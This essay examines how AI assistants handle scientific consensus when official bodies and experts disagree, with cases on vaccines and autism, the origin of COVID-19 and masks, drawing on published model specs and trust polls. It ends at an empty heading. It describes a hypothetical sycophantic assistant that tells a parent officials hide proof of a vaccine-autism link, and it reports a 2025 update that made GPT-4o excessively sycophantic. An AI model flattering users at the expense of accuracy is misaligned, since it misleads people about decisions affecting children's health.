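# How AI assistants that defer to scientific consensus lose legitimacy with distrustful users

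## What deferring to scientific consensus means, and what legitimacy is

AI assistants are general-purpose chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok. People ask them about medicine, climate and food, among other subjects. Where the science is settled, assistants usually answer with the scientific consensus, the position that nearly all relevant experts hold based on the accumulated evidence. Most users want this. But a distrustful user, someone who doubts the honesty or independence of the institutions behind the consensus, may take the answer as official propaganda and stop regarding the assistant as a fair source, on that question and perhaps on others.

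A parent who believes that drug companies control the health agencies might ask an assistant whether vaccines cause autism. The assistant replies that health agencies agree that vaccines do not. The conclusion is correct, but the only reason the assistant gives is the word of agencies the parent suspects, so the parent learns little except which side the assistant seems to be on.

### Consensus, official position and own assessment

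"Health authorities agree" runs together several things that an assistant could report separately.

Scientific consensus means that nearly all relevant experts hold a position and that they hold it because of the evidence. The parent may well accept that the experts agree, but rejects the second part, believing that they agree because somebody pays them to. Repeating more firmly that the experts agree doesn't address this objection.

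The official position is what a government or international body currently states. It usually follows the scientific consensus but can depart from it. The World Health Organization (WHO) reaffirmed in December 2025 that vaccines do not cause autism, according to UN News' *WHO expert group reaffirms no link between vaccines and autism* (2025). But since November 2025, *Autism and Vaccines*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), has stated that studies "have not ruled out" a link. So the assistant's sentence about health authorities is false if taken literally, though its conclusion about vaccines is right. Many distrustful people don't distinguish the official position from the consensus. On the radio programme Science Friday, the host recalled a listener who distrusted anything the government said and assumed that science came from the government. Naomi Oreskes, a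 historian of science at Harvard, answered that not all science does, and called the idea a popular misconception.

The assistant's own assessment would weigh the studies themselves, and on vaccines it would be more detailed than either of the other answers. For the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine, even the CDC acknowledges that major reviews found strong evidence of no association with autism, though all of it is observational. For the vaccines against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough, a 2012 review by the US Institute of Medicine found too little evidence to decide either way. Later work narrows that gap. Those vaccines contain small amounts of aluminium salts, and the WHO's vaccine safety committee found no association between these salts in vaccines and autism, according to UN News. The committee drew partly on a Danish national study of children born between 1997 and 2018.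 An honest assessment would still conclude that there is "no link", with more direct evidence for some vaccines than for others.

An answer of this kind gives the parent checkable evidence to argue with, meaning facts and reasoning that a user can test without first trusting the institution that produced them. Unlike the consensus, though, it is one reader's verdict, and nobody has reviewed it. The philosopher Boaz Miller points out in *When is consensus knowledge based?* that the standard methods for combining studies can give different results for the same evidence, and that all of them need judgement. An assistant would need a very good reason to set its own reading above that of a whole field, but much less reason to report both and make clear which is which.

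### Why people and models rely on testimony

Very few people who believe that vaccines do not cause autism have checked the evidence themselves. In *Why Should We Trust Science?*, an excerpt from her 2019 book, Oreskes compares scientists to plumbers, whom people rely on because they are trained and licensed. A society that refused to rely on experts, she argues, would come to a standstill. She denies that this reliance is faith, because a sensible customer checks a plumber's references and a sensible reader can check a scientist's record in the same way. A history of error or exaggeration, or money from an interested party, justifies caution. A parent who asks about drug-company funding is therefore asking the kind of question that Oreskes, a defender of science, recommends.

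Language models depend on testimony even more heavily. A model has run no trials and examined no children. It learned from text that people wrote, and a search tool only brings it more text. Its own assessment of the evidence also depends on testimony, since anyone who weighs the Danish study must largely trust the Danish records and the statisticians who analysed them. In practice, an assistant can either accept a committee's conclusion or accept the reported data and reason from there.

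Deference means adopting a position because an authority holds it, rather than because one has weighed the evidence oneself. In *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) describe a strict version called the pre-emption thesis, which they take from the philosopher Linda Zagzebski. On this thesis, a trusted authority's word replaces the listener's own weighing of the evidence rather than adding to it, as when a patient simply takes the dose the doctor prescribes.

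This explains why the assistant's reply fails so completely with the parent. "Health authorities agree" is a sufficient reason for a listener who trusts those authorities, but it gives a distrustful parent very little reason to believe the claim, because it includes none of the evidence that persuaded them. Citing the Danish study would at least give the parent some evidence to consider.

Lack and colleagues argue that people also treat chatbots themselves as authorities, and they report that fewer than 1% of people who see Google's AI summaries click through to verify them. They contrast a chatbot with a washing machine that predicts when its cycle will end. The owner can check the prediction against a clock and soon learns how far to rely on it. The parent can't check the vaccine answer this way and must judge the assistant by other signs, including which institutions it sides with.

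### When agreement counts as evidence

One version of the parent's suspicion is reasonable. Miller argues that agreement among scientists does not by itself indicate knowledge, since they may agree because they share a bias or face a common enemy. He argues that an outsider who cannot check a claim may infer it from expert agreement only if shared knowledge is the best explanation for that agreement.

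He starts from a test that the philosopher Alvin Goldman proposed. A second expert's agreement adds weight only if that expert is more likely to agree when the claim is true than when it is false. In numbers, what matters is a ratio:

P(expert agrees | claim is true) / P(expert agrees | claim is false)

A guru's disciple repeats whatever the guru teaches, so the disciple is as likely to agree with a false claim as a true one. The ratio of those probabilities is 1, and a thousand disciples add nothing to the guru's own word. If an expert who works independently would agree 90% of the time when the claim is true and 30% of the time when it is false, the ratio is 3, and two such experts together multiply the odds in favour of the claim by 9. The parent thinks health agencies resemble the disciples. The probability a user gives to a source saying the same thing whether or not it is true can be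 called suspicion of capture.

Scientists have sometimes hidden their disagreements to appear united. Miller cites a 1956 report by the US National Academy of Sciences on the biological effects of radiation, in which leading geneticists concealed major disagreements about safe doses. They feared physicists would otherwise claim the subject, and they believed the public could not cope well with uncertainty.

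Goldman's test is too strict for individual scientists, who usually know more because they share results and divide up the work. Miller therefore focuses on the variety of the evidence and the make-up of the group rather than the independence of its members. Miller requires that the parties share standards of evidence and mean the same thing by their terms, since otherwise the agreement is only verbal. Several lines of evidence must appear to converge, with no contrary findings ignored or suppressed. The group must also be socially diverse, including in who pays its members. Each of these conditions can be met to a greater or lesser degree.

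His argument for diversity closely fits the parent's case. Suppose population studies and chemical studies all supported a consensus that passive smoking does not raise the risk of lung cancer, and we then discovered that tobacco companies had funded every one of them. The studies would still agree, but the industry's influence would explain their agreement better than knowledge would.

The history of peptic ulcers shows how a wrong consensus can last without anyone directing it. For about thirty years from the mid-1950s, doctors agreed that excess stomach acid caused the ulcers. A prominent scientist had published what looked like a refutation of the rival bacterial theory, and accepted physiology suggested that bacteria could not survive in the stomach. Drug companies sold patented antacids for a chronic illness and had little reason to support a theory that implied a one-time cure. Miller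 uses the case to show that separate pressures can all favor the same view. Barry Marshall infected himself with the bacterium in 1984 and cured himself with antibiotics, and he and Robin Warren later won the Nobel Prize. A parent could fairly cite this as proof that commercial interests can help sustain a medical error, although evidence from two outsiders slowly overturned it.

Oreskes places more weight on that process of correction. She bases trust in science on its sustained contact with the world and on its social procedures, such as peer review and the continued testing of published claims as other scientists try to build on them. These procedures keep any one person's biases from controlling the result. She also wants scientists to explain both what they know and how they know it.

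Open criticism leaves room for dissenters, and a field can still have a consensus when some experts disagree. Miller calculates that if each of 100 experts has a 95% chance of accepting a claim, the chance that all 100 accept it is below 1%, while the chance that more than 90 do is about 97%. An outsider should ask whether the field answered the dissenters' objections, rather than merely outnumbering them.

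Scientists answered doubts about vaccines and autism. In the UN's *WHO / TEDROS PRESSER* (2025), WHO director-general Tedros Adhanom Ghebreyesus recounted that the 1998 *Lancet* paper claiming to show a link later proved fraudulent and that the journal retracted it. Retraction alone would leave open whether a link exists, but researchers went on to test the question. Good Morning America quoted Susan Kressly, president of the American Academy of Pediatrics, as counting more than 40 high-quality studies since 1998, with over 5.6 million people.

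The other conditions hold up fairly well too. UN News reported that the WHO committee's latest review covered 31 studies from several countries and examined both vaccines in general and the preservative thiomersal. The studies vary more in population and ingredient than in method, so a sceptic may reasonably ask about blind spots that observational studies share. The capture theory is harder to apply to people with the opposite motives. Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*, found that the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and his anti-vaccine allies had produced no evidence of a link after more than a year of research.

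The parent still has to rely on testimony, since facts about funding and diversity also come from other people. But those facts are easier to check, because a parent can look up who paid for a study far more easily than repeat it.

### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is a user's judgement that the assistant is a fair and proper source to consult, even when its answer is unwelcome. Unwelcome answers test this judgement, because a user can accept a welcome answer without thinking its source is fair. Theories of procedural justice, which concern how fair people think a decision process is, offer one explanation of why people accept decisions that go against them.

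Legitimacy in this sense is the user's judgement, which can be mistaken, so a manipulative assistant may have more of it than a scrupulous one. Lack and colleagues use "legitimate" differently, for authority that a user is right to grant because they understand what the tool can and cannot do. Designers should want the two senses to coincide.

Trust is narrower than legitimacy. It is the expectation that a source's statements will be accurate, and it varies by subject. The parent may trust the assistant completely on tax forms and still think it has no business making judgments about vaccines. Someone can also regard a family doctor as a fair and proper person to ask while expecting her to be wrong now and then.

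Persuasion is a change of belief, and it can happen without legitimacy. Suppose the assistant mentions the Danish study, and the parent looks it up hoping to find a flaw, finds none that matters, and drops the idea that aluminium in vaccines causes autism. The parent may still believe that the company built the assistant to defend the drug industry, and may decide never to ask it a medical question again.

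User satisfaction is how much someone likes the exchange. Suppose a different assistant congratulates the parent on seeing through the agencies and adds that officials are hiding proof of a link. The parent enjoys the conversation, rates it highly and comes back the next day, more firmly wrong about a decision that affects a child's health. This assistant may even gain legitimacy in the parent's eyes, though it has never had to deliver bad news. The rating would count as a success, and a survey of beliefs before and after would show that the parent had become more misinformed, but neither would show whether the parent would accept an answer they didn't want from this assistant.

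Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy. The assistant that congratulates the parent is sycophantic. An assistant can agree that industry money can distort research without being sycophantic, because that part of the parent's case is true.

Condescension is treating someone as less able to weigh evidence than they are. The geneticists of 1956 did this to the whole public, and an assistant does it to the parent when it withholds the studies and says only that experts have looked into the matter.

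## Which authority an assistant follows when officials and scientists disagree

On most questions of settled science, an assistant can treat the official position and the scientific consensus as the same, because governments usually repeat what scientists have concluded. This stopped working for vaccines and autism in November 2025, when the CDC changed its website so that it no longer matched the consensus. OpenAI had already published rules on which evidence its models should prefer, and Anthropic published slightly different ones two months after the CDC's change.

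### What the developers' rules ask for

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how its models should behave. In the 27 October 2025 version, OpenAI (2025) tells the model to answer factual questions with evidence from reliable sources, "emphasizing positions with the strongest scientific support". If a topic has several sides, the model should give the best arguments for each and divide its attention according to "their level of acceptance and evidential support". If there is no valid opposing view, it should answer plainly and avoid false neutrality.

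This clause names no official bodies and doesn't define "reliable". In October 2025, almost anyone's list of reliable sources on vaccines would have included the CDC. The accepted view can also differ from what the evidence supports. In the 1980s, Marshall and Warren had good evidence about the cause of peptic ulcers, but few doctors believed them. A model following the clause then would have had to choose between the evidence and the accepted view.

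The Chain of Command in OpenAI's Model Spec is a ranking that determines whose instructions the model follows when OpenAI, a developer and a user want different things. A web page that the model retrieves has no authority in that ranking by default, so instructions on a government site don't bind the model, but it must still assess whether the site's claims are true. Developers and users may override the Model Spec's clause on evidence, so a health department could build a chatbot on an OpenAI model and have it present the department's own view. In ChatGPT, OpenAI forbids outside customisation that would introduce biases or omissions and so undermine users' ability to form informed opinions.

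Anthropic is more explicit about officials. In *Claude's Constitution*, which the company uses to train its Claude models, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) ask for calibrated uncertainty based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this puts Claude at odds with official scientific or government bodies. (A calibrated speaker is right about nine times in ten when claiming to be 90% sure.) They also want Claude to "disagree with experts when it has good reason to", and they count deliberately vague answers, given to avoid controversy, as a breach of honesty.

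Claude decides what makes a reason good enough, in keeping with a general preference for judgement over rules. Askell and colleagues acknowledge that rules are more predictable, make violations easier for outsiders to spot, and make sense where individual judgement may not be robust enough. They also point out that Claude talks with a great many people at once, so nudging them all towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

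Google's published guidelines for its Gemini app are closer to deference, at least in medicine. The harmful inaccuracies they list for Gemini to avoid include medical information that conflicts with established scientific or medical consensus, or with evidence-based practice. xAI began publishing Grok's standing instructions in May 2025. In a version from that July, xAI told Grok to look for sources representing all sides and to assume that subjective viewpoints in the media are biased. This gives Grok some of the distrustful user's suspicion, but it doesn't help Grok choose between a government agency and a medical society when the two disagree.

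OpenAI has revised its rules several times since. In August 2026, according to its *Model Release Notes*, it clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. For example, a parent might ask which vaccines to skip "now that the CDC admits they cause autism", which the CDC has not done. On 29 October 2026 the company reorganised the document around five values, as it explained in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz went through the changes line by line in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) and judged the new version philosophically and practically similar to the old one. He quotes a new passage warning against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" and so replaces the user's judgement with its own. The passage is about people's goals, but a model that privately overrules a field of science raises a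 similar worry. Anthropic seems to have changed its rules less. In late November 2026, the online version of *Claude's Constitution* still opened with nearly the same preface as in January.

Published rules are evidence of what a developer wants, but its models may not follow them. Anthropic warns in *Claude's new constitution* (2026) that Claude's outputs might not always match the document's ideals, and OpenAI concedes that its production models do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec. *SpecEval* (2025), a study of this gap, cites an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o excessively sycophantic even though OpenAI's rules prohibited sycophancy.

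### The CDC's page on vaccines and autism

For years the CDC's website said that research showed "no link between receiving vaccines and developing autism spectrum disorder", and cited the agency's own 2013 study. On 19 November 2025, the CDC replaced this with a statement that the claim "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence, arguing that studies "have not ruled out" an effect of vaccines given in infancy (HealthDay, 2025). It also alleged that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. The health department told Good Morning America that it was updating the site to reflect "gold standard, evidence-based science".

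The CDC kept the old heading, "Vaccines do not cause autism", on the page but added an asterisk. Senator Bill Cassidy, whose vote was important to Kennedy's confirmation as health secretary, had said Kennedy assured him the CDC would not remove such statements. Newser's *CDC Adds Asterisk to Page on Autism, Vaccines* (2025) observed that Kennedy had kept his word, though probably not in the way Cassidy imagined. An assistant that retrieved only the heading could cite the CDC as saying the opposite of its current position.

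The new wording relies on an ambiguity in "ruled out". No study can show that an effect is exactly zero, only how large an undetected effect could be. In 2019 Anders Hviid and colleagues published a study of 657,461 Danish children, about 1% of whom were diagnosed with autism. Children who had the MMR vaccine were diagnosed at 0.93 times the rate of those who hadn't (95% confidence interval 0.85 to 1.02). The top of that range is a 2% relative increase, or about two extra diagnoses per 10,000 children, and the best estimate is a slight decrease. The later Danish study of aluminium salts, which is more relevant to vaccines given in early infancy, likewise makes anything but small effects unlikely. So "not ruled out" is true in a sense that also applies to almost any harmless thing people have studied, but readers will probably take it to mean much more.

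Scientific and medical bodies rejected the CDC's change within days. In Michigan Public's *The CDC revives debunked 'link' between childhood vaccines and autism* (2025), Susan Kressly of the American Academy of Pediatrics noted that the studies came from independent researchers in seven countries and called on the CDC to stop spending public money on false claims. A group of national autism and disability organisations wrote in AUCD's *Leading Autism and Disability Organizations Statement on CDC’s Vaccines and Autism Page* (2025) that the agency's new claim "is false". A University of Minnesota epidemiologist quoted in Scientific American's *CDC Vaccine Website Promotes Antiscience Claims of Autism Ties* called the change a tragedy.

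Some autism researchers now talk about the CDC much as distrustful parents did before. One of them, in The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*, expected "more unreliable statements coming from the junta that took over" the agency. This researcher suspects the agency has been captured, as those parents suspected of the old CDC, and either suspicion can be checked by looking at how the agency reached its view.

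A year later, the CDC still holds its new position. It also announced on the revised page that the health department was conducting a comprehensive assessment of the causes of autism.

Little public evidence shows how assistants have handled the change. In Wichita Liberty's *Updated*, a blogger evaluated the CDC's text with research help from Claude and concluded that the original was accurate and that the new content contradicts decades of research. This is one anecdote, and the blogger may have steered the result. A proper audit would ask several assistants the same question many times, in the words of trusting and distrustful users, with web search on and off. It would record each assistant's conclusion, which authority it named, and whether it described that authority's current position correctly.

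The search setting matters because a model learns most of what it knows from text written before its training ended. Without search, a model trained on years of the CDC's earlier statements may report that the CDC finds no link, but with search it may retrieve the new page. If it always followed the CDC, it would give the same parent opposite answers depending on a setting the parent may never have noticed. If it instead keeps its conclusion and stops treating the CDC as an authority without saying so, it is right about vaccines, but a user who has seen it cite the agency for years may decide that it quotes officials only when they agree with it.

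### The origin of COVID-19

In the vaccine case, a government agency moved away from a consensus backed by strong evidence. During the pandemic, scientists themselves sometimes claimed more agreement or certainty than they had.

On 19 February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories suggesting that COVID-19 does not have a natural origin". Peter Daszak, who organised it, ran an organisation that had passed US research money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology, the laboratory some people suspected was the source of the virus. The signatories declared no competing interests, and *The Lancet* did not publish a fuller disclosure from Daszak until June 2021. In March 2020, Kristian Andersen and four colleagues published *The proximal origin of SARS-CoV-2* in *Nature Medicine*. They argued from the genome that nobody had engineered the virus, and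 added, "we do not believe that any type of laboratory-based scenario is plausible".

The evidence available at the time supported a weaker statement. Most of the first hospital patients described in the medical literature had a connection to a Wuhan market that sold live animals, and earlier coronaviruses had spread to people from animals. But nobody had found an infected animal, and outsiders had no access to the laboratory's records. Andersen and his co-authors wrote in the same paper that it was currently impossible to prove or disprove the other theories. In private messages from early February, which a US congressional committee released in 2023, Andersen had called a laboratory escape very likely. He told the committee that he had changed his mind as data came in, including data on related viruses in pangolins. Scientists should change their minds in response to new data, but readers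 of the paper could not see how recently its lead author had favored the laboratory explanation.

Later evidence has mostly favoured the market. In 2022 Michael Worobey and colleagues showed in *Science* that the earliest known cases clustered around it, including cases with no known link to it. In a survey of 168 experts that the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute published in 2024, the average probability was 77% for a natural origin and 21% for a research accident. The scientists of 2020 may well have been right about where the virus came from, but they were wrong to call the idea of an accident a conspiracy theory, since experts with far more evidence still gave it about one chance in five.

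Officials now disagree with one another about the origin of COVID-19. The CIA said in January 2025, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely than a natural one, and in April the White House published a web page presenting a laboratory leak as the true origin. In June the WHO's expert group reported that the available evidence leaned towards an animal origin. It added that China had not supplied the data needed to settle the matter and that every hypothesis remained open.

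In February 2021, Facebook made the early consensus on the origin of COVID-19 into a rule and began removing posts claiming that people had made the virus. It stopped in May, on the day President Biden ordered US intelligence agencies to look again at the origin. The claim that the virus was man-made is narrower than the claim that it leaked from a laboratory, and the evidence against it was better. Even so, a user whose post was removed in March could reasonably conclude that Facebook had been enforcing an opinion.

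### Early advice on masks

On 29 February 2020 the US surgeon general, Jerome Adams, told the public on Twitter to stop buying masks. He wrote in the same tweet that masks were "NOT effective" at keeping the general public from catching the coronavirus and that health workers needed them. Readers could easily see a problem, because a mask that protects a nurse presumably also gives a bus passenger some protection. The CDC recommended cloth face coverings for everyone on 3 April. The WHO waited until June before advising governments to encourage them where the virus was spreading and people could not keep apart.

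In February, hospitals were short of masks, and the few trials of mask-wearing in the community, mostly against influenza, were too small to settle much. Honest advice could have been "We don't know how much masks help the public, and nurses need them more." Adams instead treated the lack of evidence for a benefit as evidence that there was none. Experts elsewhere did not share his certainty. In late March George Gao, who headed China's disease-control agency, told *Science* that Americans and Europeans were making a big mistake by not wearing masks.

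Officials then overstated the case for masks. In September 2020 Robert Redfield, the CDC's director, told senators that a mask might protect him more reliably than a vaccine. The trials that followed supported a more modest claim. In Denmark, Henning Bundgaard and colleagues found infections in 1.8% of people they had advised to wear surgical masks and 2.1% of the rest, a difference that chance could easily explain. Jason Abaluck and colleagues promoted masks in Bangladeshi villages and cut symptomatic infections by roughly a tenth, although fewer than half the villagers wore masks properly. When a Cochrane review pooled such trials in 2023 and found little or no difference, commentators announced that masks don't work. Cochrane's editor-in-chief, Karla Soares-Weiser, explained that the results were inconclusive and that the review had assessed programmes to promote masks, which many people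 ignored.

### What overstatement does to trust

The best evidence on how more candid officials would have affected the public in 2020 comes from experiments with smaller stakes. *Transparent communication about negative features of COVID-19 vaccines decreases acceptance but increases trust* (Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues, 2021) reports tests on more than 13,000 Danes and Americans, who read about a vaccine in either vague, reassuring terms or open ones. When the open version disclosed drawbacks, fewer people wanted the vaccine, but trust in the health authorities rose. Vague reassurance did not make people more willing to take the vaccine, and it lowered trust and increased belief in conspiracy theories.

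In survey experiments on pandemic forecasts, published in *Science Advances* in 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner found that playing down uncertainty could win support at first, but that having to change the forecast later could wipe out the gain or reduce trust in science. Admitting uncertainty seems to do little harm to trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles and colleagues, also in 2020, found that giving a range around a number reduced trust in the number and its source only slightly, while vaguer verbal statements of uncertainty reduced it more.

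These experiments measured reactions to short texts soon after people read them, so they can't show how much trust the *Lancet* statement or the surgeon general's message destroyed. They are still evidence against the idea that officials must sound certain to be believed, and they suggest that being candid about a drawback may reduce compliance somewhat in the short term.

### Three policies compared

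An assistant could follow the relevant official body, follow the expert consensus, or weigh the evidence directly. The table shows roughly what each policy would have produced.

| Question and date | Follow the official body | Follow the expert consensus | Weigh the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do vaccines cause autism? (late 2026) | CDC: not ruled out. WHO: no | No | No, with more direct evidence for some vaccines than others |
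| Where did COVID-19 come from? (spring 2020) | WHO: probably animals | Animals, if prominent papers count as a consensus | Probably animals, with an accident possible |
| The same question (2025) | White House: a laboratory. WHO group: leaning towards animals | Probably animals, with a substantial minority in doubt | Probably animals, with key data missing |
| Should the public wear masks? (March 2020) | US: no. China: yes | None had formed | Some benefit likely, size unknown, and hospitals need them first |

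An assistant can't simply follow the official body, because there is more than one and they sometimes disagree. Following the WHO on vaccines gives users the right impression, while following the CDC misleads them. But nobody could have written "prefer the WHO" into a model's rules in 2024 without already knowing how the dispute would turn out, and the WHO was slower than the CDC on masks. Officials also have goals besides describing the evidence. Adams wanted to protect the supply of masks, which was a sound aim but didn't justify calling them ineffective. An assistant that repeats such a statement presents a rationing decision as a medical claim.

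Official bodies are still the right source for their own rules and recommendations. If the parent asks which vaccines a state requires for school, or what the CDC currently recommends, the answer is whatever the authority has decided, regardless of the assistant's opinion of the evidence.

Following the expert consensus works much better on vaccines, since pediatricians and autism researchers kept their position when the agency changed its own. It worked worst in the first months of the pandemic, when there was hardly time for a consensus to form. A letter with 27 signatures is a poor sample of virologists, and signing a public letter is different from privately estimating a probability. A model would have trouble noticing these problems because it learns about a consensus from text, where a hundred news stories based on one paper can look like a hundred experts. In the 1970s, a model following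 this policy would also have told people with ulcers that stomach acid was the cause, without expressing any doubt.

The last column of the table looks best, but it was filled in partly with hindsight. Ivermectin shows how weighing evidence in real time can go wrong. In mid-2021 Andrew Bryant and colleagues pooled the existing trials and estimated that the drug cut deaths from COVID-19 by 62%, with a confidence interval well above zero. The WHO had advised against using it outside trials. A reader who relied on the pooled estimate would have sided with Bryant and felt well supported. Within weeks a preprint server withdrew one of the most favourable studies, after a student in London noticed that blocks of its patient records appeared to be duplicated. Gilmar Reis and colleagues then randomised 1,358 patients in Brazil and found that 14.7% of those on ivermectin needed hospital care or long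 emergency observation, against 16.3% on placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Even if the arithmetic in the pooled analysis was correct, the answer could still be wrong because some of the data were not real. An assistant that reads only published reports has the same weakness. It would have given millions of people the wrong answer at once, fluently and with figures, which is how a distrustful user might like to receive evidence.

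A small calculation shows when a model should back its own reading against a field's. Suppose that, on yes-or-no questions, the field is right with probability f and the model with probability m, and that they make their mistakes independently. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, and the chance that it is the field is:

f(1 − m) / [f(1 − m) + m(1 − f)]

If a mature field is right 98% of the time, a model is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the model would be wrong in 84% of the cases where it overruled the field. If the field's consensus is hasty and right only 70% of the time, the model would be wrong in just 21% of those cases, and deference would be the worse policy. These numbers are invented, and assuming independence favors the model, which learned from the field's papers and will share many of its mistakes. Shared mistakes never show up as disagreements,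 so a model's agreement with a consensus adds less support than it seems to.

The result depends mostly on f, which an assistant can investigate. Miller's conditions, such as varied lines of evidence and researchers with different funders, are ways to estimate it. Weighing evidence about how a consensus formed is easier than redoing the science, and it gives the assistant a practical way to apply Anthropic's standard of a "good reason" to disagree with experts. An assistant that disagrees with a field or a government should be able to name the specific fault that justifies doing so. In the spring of 2020, it could have said that the scientists had dismissed a laboratory accident without seeing the laboratory's records. On vaccines and autism, the CDC has alleged that health authorities ignored studies supporting a link. That would be a real fault by Miller's conditions, but when Seitz and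 Armour reported in 2026, more than a year of research by Kennedy and his allies had produced no evidence of a link.

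## Who distrusts scientific institutions, and what they distrust

Most Americans trust scientists, and very few reject them outright. In October 2025, the US polling organisation Pew Research Center asked 2,565 Americans how much confidence they had in scientists "to act in the best interests of the public". Of these, 28% had a great deal of confidence, 49% a fair amount, 19% not too much and 3% none at all (Pew Research Center, 2026). Pew asked a similar number of other people about medical scientists, and 5% had no confidence in them. Roughly ten million Americans, or 3% to 5% of adults, therefore strongly distrust scientists, and a little under a fifth of adults have milder doubts.

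The doubters are mostly Republicans, and many of them lost confidence during the pandemic. *Do Americans Think the Country Is Losing or Gaining Ground in Science?* (Kennedy and Kikuchi, Pew, 2026) reports confidence at 90% among Democrats and 65% among Republicans, counting independents who lean towards each party. The Republican figure fell by 22 percentage points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has hardly changed since. According to *The surprising truth about trust in science*, the share of Americans with "a great deal" of confidence in the scientific community fell sharply in 2022, as part of a wider loss of trust in civic institutions, though the share with at least some confidence has stayed above 80% for fifty years.

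Trust levels look broadly similar in other countries. Viktoria Cologna and colleagues surveyed 71,922 people in 68 countries in 2022 and 2023 and published the results in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2025. Average trust in scientists was 3.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, and no country's average fell below the midpoint. The United States averaged 3.86. But national averages can hide local distrust. In *Below the Surface* (2026), the physicist Sobkowicz points to "pockets" of distrust that become visible when people refuse to do what scientists recommend, even in countries where surveys find high trust.

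### Partisan trust in the CDC since 2025

Trust in the CDC has fallen since 2021, even though trust in scientists has been stable. Gallup found in September 2026 that only 26% of Americans rated the agency's performance as excellent or good, down from 64% in 2019 and the lowest share on record (Adkins, 2026, *Americans' opinion of the CDC hits record low*). Republicans accounted for much of the early fall, as their positive ratings dropped from 70% in 2019 to 16% in 2021. Democrats account for the recent fall. They rated the CDC more favourably than Republicans did by 46 points in 2024, but Republicans now rate it more favourably by 12. Between the 2024 and 2026 ratings, Robert Kennedy became health secretary, replaced the agency's leaders and cut back its vaccine recommendations, and the CDC changed its page on vaccines and autism.

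Other pollsters also find a steep fall in trust among Democrats, but they disagree about which party now trusts the CDC more. *One Year In* (2026), a report by Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation based on a poll of 2,205 adults, found that trust in the CDC's health recommendations fell in a year from 92% to 34% among Democrats and edged up from 63% to 67% among Republicans. The health research organisation KFF (2026) also attributes the recent decline to Democrats, but in its July poll they still trusted the agency slightly more than Republicans did.

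| Poll (2026) | What people judged | All | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health and the de Beaumont Foundation, March–April | Trust in the CDC's health recommendations | 50% | 34% | 67% |
| KFF, July | At least a fair amount of trust in the CDC for reliable health information | 51% | 58% | 49% |
| Gallup, September, reported by Adkins | The CDC's performance is excellent or good | 26% | 20% | 32% |

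The wording probably explains part of the disagreement. Someone can think an agency is doing a poor job and still believe its figures on flu cases. People may also have different parts of the CDC in mind. In February 2026 the Annenberg Public Policy Center asked 1,650 adults separately about the career scientists and the leaders of the federal health agencies, and confidence in the scientists was significantly higher (SSRS, *Americans More Confident in Career Scientists at U.S. Health Agencies Than Leaders*). Democrats may think of Kennedy when they hear "recommendations" and of the laboratory staff when they hear "reliable health information." Still, a 24-point gap among Democrats is a lot for wording to explain. Gallup's party figures are also rough, because only about 600 people answered its question on the CDC.

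Distrust of the CDC doesn't always mean distrust of the scientific consensus. Democrats' confidence in scientists was still 90% in October 2025, so many of those who have stopped trusting the CDC presumably object that it has moved away from the science. CIDRAP's *Americans increasingly trust career scientists, not leaders, at CDC, NIH, and FDA* reports that 34% of respondents in the Annenberg poll would accept the American Medical Association's advice if it disagreed with the CDC about the safety of a vaccine, while 15% would accept the CDC's. A parent who says "I don't trust the CDC" could think that the agency hid the harms of vaccines for decades or that it has recently started inventing them. An assistant has to work out which before it can give a useful answer.

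### Competence, integrity, benevolence and openness

Cologna and colleagues asked three questions about each of four parts of trust in scientists: competence, integrity (honesty), benevolence (concern for other people's welfare), and openness (listening to others and being willing to be transparent). Across the 68 countries, 78% of people thought scientists were qualified to do important research, but only 57% thought most of them were honest and 56% thought they cared about people's wellbeing. Only 42% believed scientists pay attention to other people's views.

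In a 2024 Pew survey, about nine in ten Americans considered research scientists intelligent and about two-thirds considered them honest, but nearly half said scientists feel superior to others. Pew's long-running question about confidence in scientists to act in "the best interests of the public" mostly concerns benevolence, so someone who answers "none at all" may still think scientists are very good at their jobs.

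The complaints about federal health agencies are also mainly about motives. The de Beaumont Foundation reports that in the poll used for *One Year In*, 68% agreed that leaders' personal beliefs had influenced recommendations too much. Only 44% agreed that the agencies had been trying to do the right thing, and 35% that they had represented the interests of people like them. Just 38% thought the agencies' recommendations followed the best available evidence, which could reflect doubts about the agencies' skill or their honesty. KFF found in April 2026 that fewer than half of adults were confident that the CDC, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) or the Environmental Protection Agency acts independently.

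These figures are averages over everyone, including people who trust scientists a good deal. They show that the public as a whole rates scientists lower on honesty and openness than on skill. The most distrustful people may rate scientists low on all four parts of trust, since the four ratings tend to be correlated. But the parent in the vaccine example clearly doubts the agencies' integrity.

It matters which part a user doubts, because evidence that settles one doubt may not settle another. If the parent thinks the experts are honest but mediocre, citing more of them is a good reply. An expert who is right 60% of the time has a ratio of 1.5 on Goldman's test, and ten such experts who work independently and agree would multiply the odds in favour of their claim by about 58. But if the parent thinks one funder tells all ten what to say, the ratio stays at 1 however many the assistant cites.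 Listing their qualifications doesn't help either, because cleverer people are harder to catch lying.

A parent who doubts the experts' honesty needs evidence that would look different if the experts were lying, such as data that a hostile researcher has been able to examine. Other parents doubt the experts' benevolence. Officials who mention only a vaccine's benefits can seem indifferent to the children it harms, so an assistant might bring up the small risk of fever-related seizures after the MMR vaccine before these parents do.

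### Documented reasons for distrust

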